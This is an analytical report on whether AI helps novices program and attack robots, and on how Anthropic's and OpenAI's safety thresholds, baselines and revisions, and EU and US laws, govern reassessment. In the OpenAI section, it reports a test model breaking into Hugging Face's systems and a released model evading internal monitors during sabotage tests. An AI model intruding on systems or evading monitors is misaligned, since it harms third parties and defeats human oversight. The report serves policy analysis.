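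### Project Fetch

The most direct evidence on whether people without robotics expertise can program a robot comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran in August 2025 and described in *Project Fetch* (2025). Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball.

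The teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller to get used to the robot. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that maps the surroundings), write a program to steer it, and use that program to bring back the ball. Finally, they had to make the robot track its own position, detect the ball and fetch it without human steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude came close. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

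Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the online advice was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, abandoned the easiest method and still hadn't connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected to the camera, that team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude did, but the Claude team's program was easier to use because it showed live video.

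These results are weak evidence for the size of the effect. With one team on each side, nobody can separate Claude's contribution from ordinary differences between the teams, which finished only one task apart. The hint narrowed the gap. Anthropic's choice of participants probably widened it, because they all used Claude every day and half of them suddenly had to work without it. Because the participants were novices only in robotics, the experiment does not show what someone who cannot program would have achieved.

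### The model without the team

Before the original experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the programming tasks unaided, and the model failed at the first step, connecting to the robot. Anthropic later repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the initial prompt and approved the model's commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report the averages of three trials in *Project Fetch*.

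| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four plus detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

The model was nearly 19 times as fast as the team with Claude. There were only three trials, but the times varied little, and the gap is far too large to be explained by who was on which team. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models' robotics skills. In August 2025, an assessor could reasonably have assumed that competent programmers would need several hours to connect an unfamiliar robot to a computer. Ten months later, that assumption was wrong for anyone with access to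 the new model and this kind of robot.

The model still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but knocked the ball too roughly, whereas people using the handheld controller had learned to nudge it back. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch by itself, so expertise still made a difference at this last step.

### How much depends on the controller

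Fetching a ball with a ready-made robot dog is easier than controlling a robot's joints. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several kinds of robot, mostly simulated, and several ways to control them. The models mostly failed when they had to command the joints or motors directly. None got a humanoid robot up from the floor. With a robot arm, the models' success rates on complete tasks ranged from 0 to 5.5 per cent.

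The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time, which would take about 83 commands a second. They managed one every two and a half to five seconds. The researchers paused the simulation between commands so that the results would not all depend on speed.

The models did much better when they could give simple instructions, such as a speed and a direction, to a pretrained controller that worked out the joint movements. Such controllers are widely available for commercial robot dogs. The specialists who trained the controller have done the hardest part, much as Butler did for the users of Firesheep. Whether a novice with an AI system can control a robot therefore depends heavily on what other people have published for that type of robot.

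Newer models have done better on a different test. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

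Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

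Progress has also been uneven over time. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five sets of tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. An assessor extrapolating from the year to August would have expected a gain of about two percentage points by November, but the gain was 18. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. Playground also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved.

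### From programming to attack

All of these tests measured legitimate programming. The people in Project Fetch had the robot in front of them, permission to use it and a cable to plug in. Their results are more relevant to someone who wants to misuse their own robot than to someone who wants to take over another person's and would first have to get access to it.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI security agent to look for ways to take over a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They report finding 38 vulnerabilities, and say this would previously have taken months of specialised research. In their own comparison, however, a separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, which casts doubt on that estimate. Human operators also guided the agent, and the researchers did not measure how much those operators knew. Most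 of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the weaknesses were unsophisticated and came from a lack of attention to security. This weakens their claim that AI broke down an expertise barrier, because attacking these robots may never have required much expertise. But it supports their advice that manufacturers should stop relying on attackers' lack of expertise for protection.

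Barriers other than expertise remain. The robot dog cost $16,900, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*, which exceeds the budget on RAND's scale for an entire operation by a lone professional hacker. Someone who takes over a robot avoids that cost but is limited to the machines within reach and to those machines' tools and speed limits. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* describes delays between commands and doubtful reliability as limits on AI control, though its author expects that both can be overcome.

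A failed attempt to control a robot is harder to hide than one in ordinary hacking, because the robot may fall over or break in front of witnesses, who can switch it off. But causing harm may take less control than doing useful work. During Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and turned it off before it hit anyone.

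### No threshold for robotics

The 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no separate capability threshold for robotics, meaning a level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. In its Project Fetch report, Anthropic names a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, and suggests that if its models approach that threshold, the company will need to monitor their skill with robots and other hardware, where "there might be abrupt improvement". The report gives no score that would require the company to do more than monitor.

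## AI developers' safety frameworks: thresholds defined by who is helped

The large AI developers have set thresholds of this kind for biological and chemical weapons, but not for robotics. They publish them in safety frameworks, which list the model abilities a company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will add when a model has them. Several of the thresholds mark the point at which a risk assessor's assumption that a beginner could not make a weapon would no longer hold. The developer commits to act once a beginner could make one using its model.

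To apply a threshold defined by who is helped, the company must decide who counts as a beginner and what that person could have done without the model. The same company usually runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the threshold.

### The people in the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon and another for new kinds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. The table gives the levels for biology and chemistry.

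| Threshold | Who is helped | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a weapon and use it | No tools or date given |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help that lets them create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
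| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Stand in for the specialist throughout the project | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Let the expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the laboratory work without people | No tools or date given |

Anthropic and OpenAI define beginners slightly differently. A civil engineer with a degree fits Anthropic's example but may lack the "relevant" background that OpenAI requires. Most participants in the Active Site biology trial were still undergraduates, so they had slightly less training than the graduate in Anthropic's example.

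The weapons threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework concerned help to actors with low to medium resources. That group includes trained biologists with little money as well as novices, so a trial with novices could test only part of the threshold.

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking doesn't depend on who is using the model. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. This makes sense for a field in which an AI agent can do the work itself, and it lets OpenAI rely on tests of the model alone. But a model that turned beginners into competent junior hackers might stay below High if it didn't automate a whole operation or the discovery of flaws.

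Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold. Its remaining two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic puts extra cyber safeguards on its strongest models, but the policy does not state how much help to an unskilled hacker would be too much.

### Baselines fixed to a year

OpenAI compares novices who have its model with novices who have the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. It tracks a danger only if people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools, and it gives those available in 2021 as an example.

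To see why the year matters, suppose researchers give novices a harmless laboratory task and repeat the trial as new models come out.

| Tools | Novices who succeed | Compared with 2021 tools | Compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 5% | – | – |
| 2024 model | 8% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2025 model | 13% | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2026 model | 21% | 4.2 times | 1.6 times |

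If the company treats a threefold rise as meaningful help, the 2026 model crosses the threshold when compared with the 2021 baseline. No model crosses it if each is compared only with the one before, even though four times as many novices succeed in 2026 as in 2021. The same thing can happen if the company simply gives its control group "the internet", because search engines and free chatbots now supply AI-written answers. The control group therefore improves every year, and the measured uplift shrinks.

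A fixed baseline year has its own drawbacks. Researchers in 2026 who want a 2021 control group must keep AI answers out of its search results, and they can't undo what participants have already learned from chatbots. The choice of year also affects what counts as uplift. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so help it could already give counts as uplift against OpenAI's baseline but not against Anthropic's. Anthropic's year is also less firm, because it appears in a footnote as an example.

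An old baseline also leaves out the help that rival models already give. For each danger, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a new series, therefore considers both how much risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The first question needs a current baseline, but an old one suits the second better because risk measured against it includes the help that AI already gives.

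Anthropic and OpenAI each give a baseline year for only one of their two weapons thresholds. Anthropic gives one for the specialist team but not for the graduate, and OpenAI gives one for the novice but not for the expert. Without a fixed year, the baseline for Anthropic's lower threshold, the graduate one, is more likely to shift, because "significantly help" could come to mean help beyond whatever AI people already use.

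Anthropic has also removed dates from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, the company defined this threshold partly as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), readers found this ambiguous because it could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers. The April version specified faster progress and replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research.

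In July Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace the company has seen without much help from AI. If AI doubled the pace of research while other sources of progress declined, the overall pace could stay level. That could have crossed the threshold under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a level pace would not show. The reason is coherent, but the change also shows that a company can alter the result of an assessment by changing the baseline, even if the model and evidence stay the same.

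### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It has since changed its description of this more capable attacker twice. By April 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect, the example of such an attacker was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Version 3.3 changed nearly every part of the definition on 26 May.

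| | Before version 3.3 | Since version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds, from design to use |
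| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Nothing stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic explained the revision only briefly, saying that it would "better track the threat model of concern". The February Risk Report suggests that the old definition may not have matched the threat. In the report's summary, Anthropic described the threat as coming from moderately resourced actors, but it then concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help actors who were already well resourced, and could not give novices enough help to develop such weapons. Moderately resourced teams fall between these two groups. The new definition at least names the kind of team that the company had been assessing.

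Critics could argue that Anthropic's new wording narrows the threshold. A model that saved an expert team a year of work could have met the old definition. To meet the new one, it must do the work of a rare specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, through every stage of the project. In other respects the threshold is wider, because the damage no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, and the 2023 comparison keeps the growing use of AI from hiding how much a model helps.

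The change matters only if a model can help experts a great deal without replacing the best of them. The biology studies suggest that models pass through such a stage, since biologists with Claude Mythos Preview wrote much better plans, but assessors considered none of them fully workable. With a model at that stage, Anthropic can clearly stay below the threshold more easily under the new definition.

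Crossing the threshold would change less in practice than it appears to. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons, extended to more kinds of request. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share them with policymakers. The policy's much stricter measures, including security meant to stop well-staffed attackers, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

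### Precautionary decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It had not established that the model had done so. ASL-3 includes automatic filters on dangerous requests, checks on users who ask for an exemption, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model.

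The decision followed from a rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which required its staff to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Until then, the company had relied on tests specified in advance. A company working this way drops its assumption about attackers' skill once the evidence no longer supports it, even if nobody has shown that a novice can succeed. This suits biology, where models now beat experts on written tests but a laboratory trial takes months.

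OpenAI also began to prepare before it was certain that its models had reached the High level for biology. In June 2025, as they approached that level, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Acting early has drawbacks, because filters can block legitimate researchers and a company that applies its strongest safeguards to every doubtful case has fewer left to add later. But wrongly deciding that a model is harmless could do far more harm, so a developer does not need to think a threshold has probably been crossed before acting.

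Anthropic has not applied the approach evenly. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the old one. The current version has no threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add an earlier or more easily measured threshold.

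Anthropic has continued to conclude that its models fall short of the threshold for new weapons. The February Risk Report rated the risk from such weapons as "low", but "with substantial uncertainty", and called the threat model inherently uncertain. It rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible.

The company reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but thought the assessment relied too heavily on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

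The reviewers also doubted whether one of the automated tests had brought out the model's best performance. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, on a design problem that human specialists could work on for two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the specialists had two to ten times the resources. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion about weapons before release, although outsiders had checked some other risks.

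A small panel is understandable for this threshold, because perhaps a few hundred people in the world can do the work it concerns, and few of them will be available to test a model. But with so few experts, one person's opinion can decide the outcome. The company may then describe much the same evidence as either "we could not rule it out" or "our experts think not", and that choice determines whether it acts.

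### OpenAI's reassessment of Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's highest level for hacking if it meets either of two definitions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

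| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an unreleased model |
| 18 August | Described the work it had paused and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
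| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI gave its first notice unusually quickly, within a day or so of the decision. It wrote that results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to its conclusion "last night", and a later post dates the decision to 7 August.

The notice came soon after another unreleased OpenAI model, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped in response to the two events. After the break-in, it paused research work in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access, until staff had checked each job. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to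 release.

After the decision on Astra, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. A significant number of those jobs were still paused on 18 August. The company also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only for training and testing. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for that work by about 20 per cent.

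These expensive steps are the best evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does. But OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have paused for the test results alone.

OpenAI did less than its framework seems to require. The framework said that, for a model with Critical capabilities, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them when it wrote the rule. In August it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under tighter controls. A possible defence is that OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, only failed to rule it out, and that it had stronger safeguards by the time it confirmed the level on 1 September. But if the halt applies only after confirmation, a company can avoid it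 by delaying its final conclusion until the safeguards are ready.

OpenAI also judged for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests of attempts to get around the rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring should catch some of the rest. The company at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

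OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

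The definition of Critical also left much to judgement. OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many", and its published examples come mainly from a browser and an operating system. Treating these as enough was sensible given the size of the possible harm, but a stricter reader could have asked for more.

Critical is also the top level, so now that a model has reached it, a much more capable successor would get the same rating. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and promised a revision covering both training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

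OpenAI has since published two related documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and is working on a framework to codify this. It admits that such arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out how the company contains, tests and monitors models from research to release.

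No revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than three months after the promise. The April 2025 text still defines the levels.

### Review intervals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

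A three-day delay alone would be a weak reason to double a deadline, but Anthropic also found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Teams that skip such steps probably do need more time, and a test that is on time but understates a model's ability is of little use. The drawback of the longer deadline is that a wrong result can stand for twice as long.

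Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and practices as of a date up to 30 days before publication. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threat models, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. This is close to a dated assumption because the evidence and the date appear together, but the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold are less definite.

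The information in a report can be seven months old by the time the next one comes out. At AISI's February 2026 rate, models' time horizon on hacking tasks would nearly triple in that time. Anthropic therefore also publishes updates between reports. Publicly releasing a model triggers an update if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an update after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" in both cases.

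These triggers depend on new Anthropic models, so a study showing that novices gain more from an existing model would not clearly activate one. Neither would a rival's release or a surge in attacks. The company could discuss any of these in its next report, up to six months later.

OpenAI reviews its framework's list of dangers "periodically or when we learn significant new information", with no fixed interval. It does set fixed intervals in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind and which overlaps with the older framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months and assesses the newer framework once a year. It must also revise a report if further training or a new integration increases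 the risk.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of tests and the updating of policies among the features that developers' frameworks share. The Astra case suggests that when models are tested matters more than how often the framework is reviewed. OpenAI changed its assessment within days because it was testing a model still in development. The model went from first warning to release in 27 days, so a review every six months could have missed the entire period.

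### Flexibility and the power to move a threshold

Developers have good reasons to keep their frameworks flexible. They wrote the first ones before any model came near the thresholds, and some details proved unsuitable. Anthropic's original policy fixed the share of computing power that testers should spend on elicitation. The company dropped this requirement in 2024 because it had found that new research could make such specific methods outdated. It also decided that an early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, was too low to justify stronger safeguards, so it made reaching that threshold a trigger for further testing instead.

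The same freedom lets a company drop an inconvenient commitment. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The Decoder noted that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk did not rise. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new version as clearer and better structured, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely stated how much assurance the safeguards had to give. Sixteen months before Astra, the critique also expressed moderate concern about the hacking thresholds.

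Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may well be true, but under the new policy a competitor's conduct can weaken a safeguard even when the danger to the public is the same.

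The timing of a revision is a clue to whether a company made it because it learned something or to make compliance easier. A revision made when no model is near the threshold does not reduce what the company has to do at that point. Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company first had to meet the ASL-3 standard. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

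Anthropic justified this with an explicit assumption about skill. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded one, which a flaw in the filters is more likely to allow than theft is. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier. Anthropic also dropped the junior-researcher threshold two weeks after finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached it, and that timing raises the same doubt.

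Anthropic keeps its old policies online, usually with the differences marked, and must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Readers can therefore compare the two definitions of the specialist team word by word. The reasons for that revision are harder to follow, because Anthropic explained them in less than a sentence.

Approval remains mostly inside the companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information, although the trust can request a review at any time. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept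 or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

It can be hard for outsiders to establish even who staffs this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, shortly before the Astra decision. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

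## Laws and codes that say when an assessment must be redone

A developer that misses a review date in its own safety framework, or rewrites the framework, mainly faces criticism. Since 2025, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have made some of these reviews mandatory. A separate EU law will also require reviews from the makers of most connected hardware and software. Of these rules, only the EU's code for advanced AI models calls for a company to write down when its reasoning would no longer hold.

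### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from what these models can do. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

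Before a signatory to the Code releases a model, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". With the test results and dates that the Code also requires, this comes close to a dated assumption.

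A Model Report under the Code depends on an assumption about attackers' skill, even if the developer never states it. The Code does not explicitly require one, and the assumptions it mentions for the report concern how people will use the model and build it into other systems. But the risks a signatory must assess include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a barrier has fallen, the signatory needs a view of whom it kept out before. Testers must also get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, so they must decide how capable those attackers are.

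Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that understated the model's abilities and for the track record of similar assessments. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Cryptographers also leave a margin when they add bits to a key, but they can calculate how much security each bit adds.

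A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities have changed, for instance through more training or new tools.
- People are using the model differently, or developers have built it into new systems.
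- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or test methods have improved a great deal.

This list is wider than the triggers in Anthropic's policy, which depend on new Anthropic models. Under the list, a laboratory trial by outsiders could count as new evidence, and an attack using another company's model could count as an incident.

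| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send the first Model Report | By the model's release |
| Update it after the developer deliberately changes the model | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Update it after any other event | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Update it routinely, for the developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Send an updated report to the AI Office | Within five business days of approving it |
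| Reassess the developer's whole safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send a report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim version without delay. That version must include the justification and the conditions under which the justification would fail.

A developer can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. But people can get better at using a model that has not changed, as AISI showed by improving the set-up around one model. If outsiders made a similar improvement, the developer could argue that its model had not changed and skip the routine update, leaving only the duty to respond to new evidence.

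A developer can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, judged partly by scores on quick tests, and the developer has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. The earlier model may have gone on sale before the Code existed. The developer can still rely on an old judgement about attackers without reviewing it.

The Code itself contains an undated skill assumption. Signatories must protect their models from theft by outsiders, whom the glossary describes in almost the same terms as RAND uses for the ten-person syndicate at OC3, the middle level of its scale. If AI lets two people do the work of ten, the definition will describe a weaker attacker than the ones companies face. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission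 to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, but the Code sets no date for a review.

### OpenAI's version of the duty

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU Code and California's law. The Code calls for a public summary of the company's safety framework, and this document also serves as that summary. It commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". OpenAI takes advice on this from its internal safety group and, where available, from outside experts.

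The framework names no such conditions for any model. This is consistent with the Code, under which developers give the full Model Report to the AI Office and need to publish at most a summary, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. No developer seems to have published a list of conditions for a released model, so outsiders can't tell whether the lists contain measurable events or general remarks about progress in AI.

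OpenAI's wording is a little looser than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI undertakes to decide every six months whether an update is needed. OpenAI's version of the first exception covers models whose abilities "have not materially changed", rather than "have not changed" as in the Code. OpenAI's examples of events leave out near misses, incidents with similar models and new evidence about its tests. The looser wording doesn't reduce OpenAI's duties under the Code, but staff who work from the company's document may overlook an event that it omits.

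The framework makes one explicit assumption about attacker skill, which concerns nuclear weapons. OpenAI gives less priority to testing for nuclear risks partly because the information and expertise needed to make a weapon are "significant, and classified". It adds that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. These physical barriers make the argument stronger than one based on expertise alone. OpenAI promises more research on the subject but doesn't say what finding would change its position.

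### California and New York

Most duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, each company must publish a safety framework and review it "at least once per year". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

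A company does not have to state the assumptions behind an assessment or when they would no longer hold. The company must describe in its framework how it revisits the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates", but a company with no such criteria does not have to describe any.

Lawmakers wrote some assumptions about skill into the definition of catastrophic risk. For weapons, the definition covers "expert-level assistance" that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't cite a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already available, which avoids one problem with shifting baselines. The exclusion covers only information, however, and a model that helps a beginner work out why an experiment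 failed may provide help that no website does, even if it draws on published facts.

For hacking, the definition covers a model that carries out a cyber attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a beginner directs an AI agent may therefore fall outside it, although in most published attacks with AI, a person chose the targets and steered the work. A company could follow the law without considering how much its model helps unskilled hackers.

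From January 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department has no similar duty to review the term "expert-level assistance" or the definition of hacking, which are the parts of the law that depend on assumptions about people.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same yearly review, 30-day deadline and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and it too lacks a duty to state assumptions. But companies must describe their practices "in detail", and a new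 office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to ask for the assumptions behind an assessment without a new law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of companies, because it applies to "products with digital elements", such as software and connected devices, including internet-connected robot lawnmowers. The Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks before selling it and to keep the assessment "documented and updated as appropriate during a support period". The support period is at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

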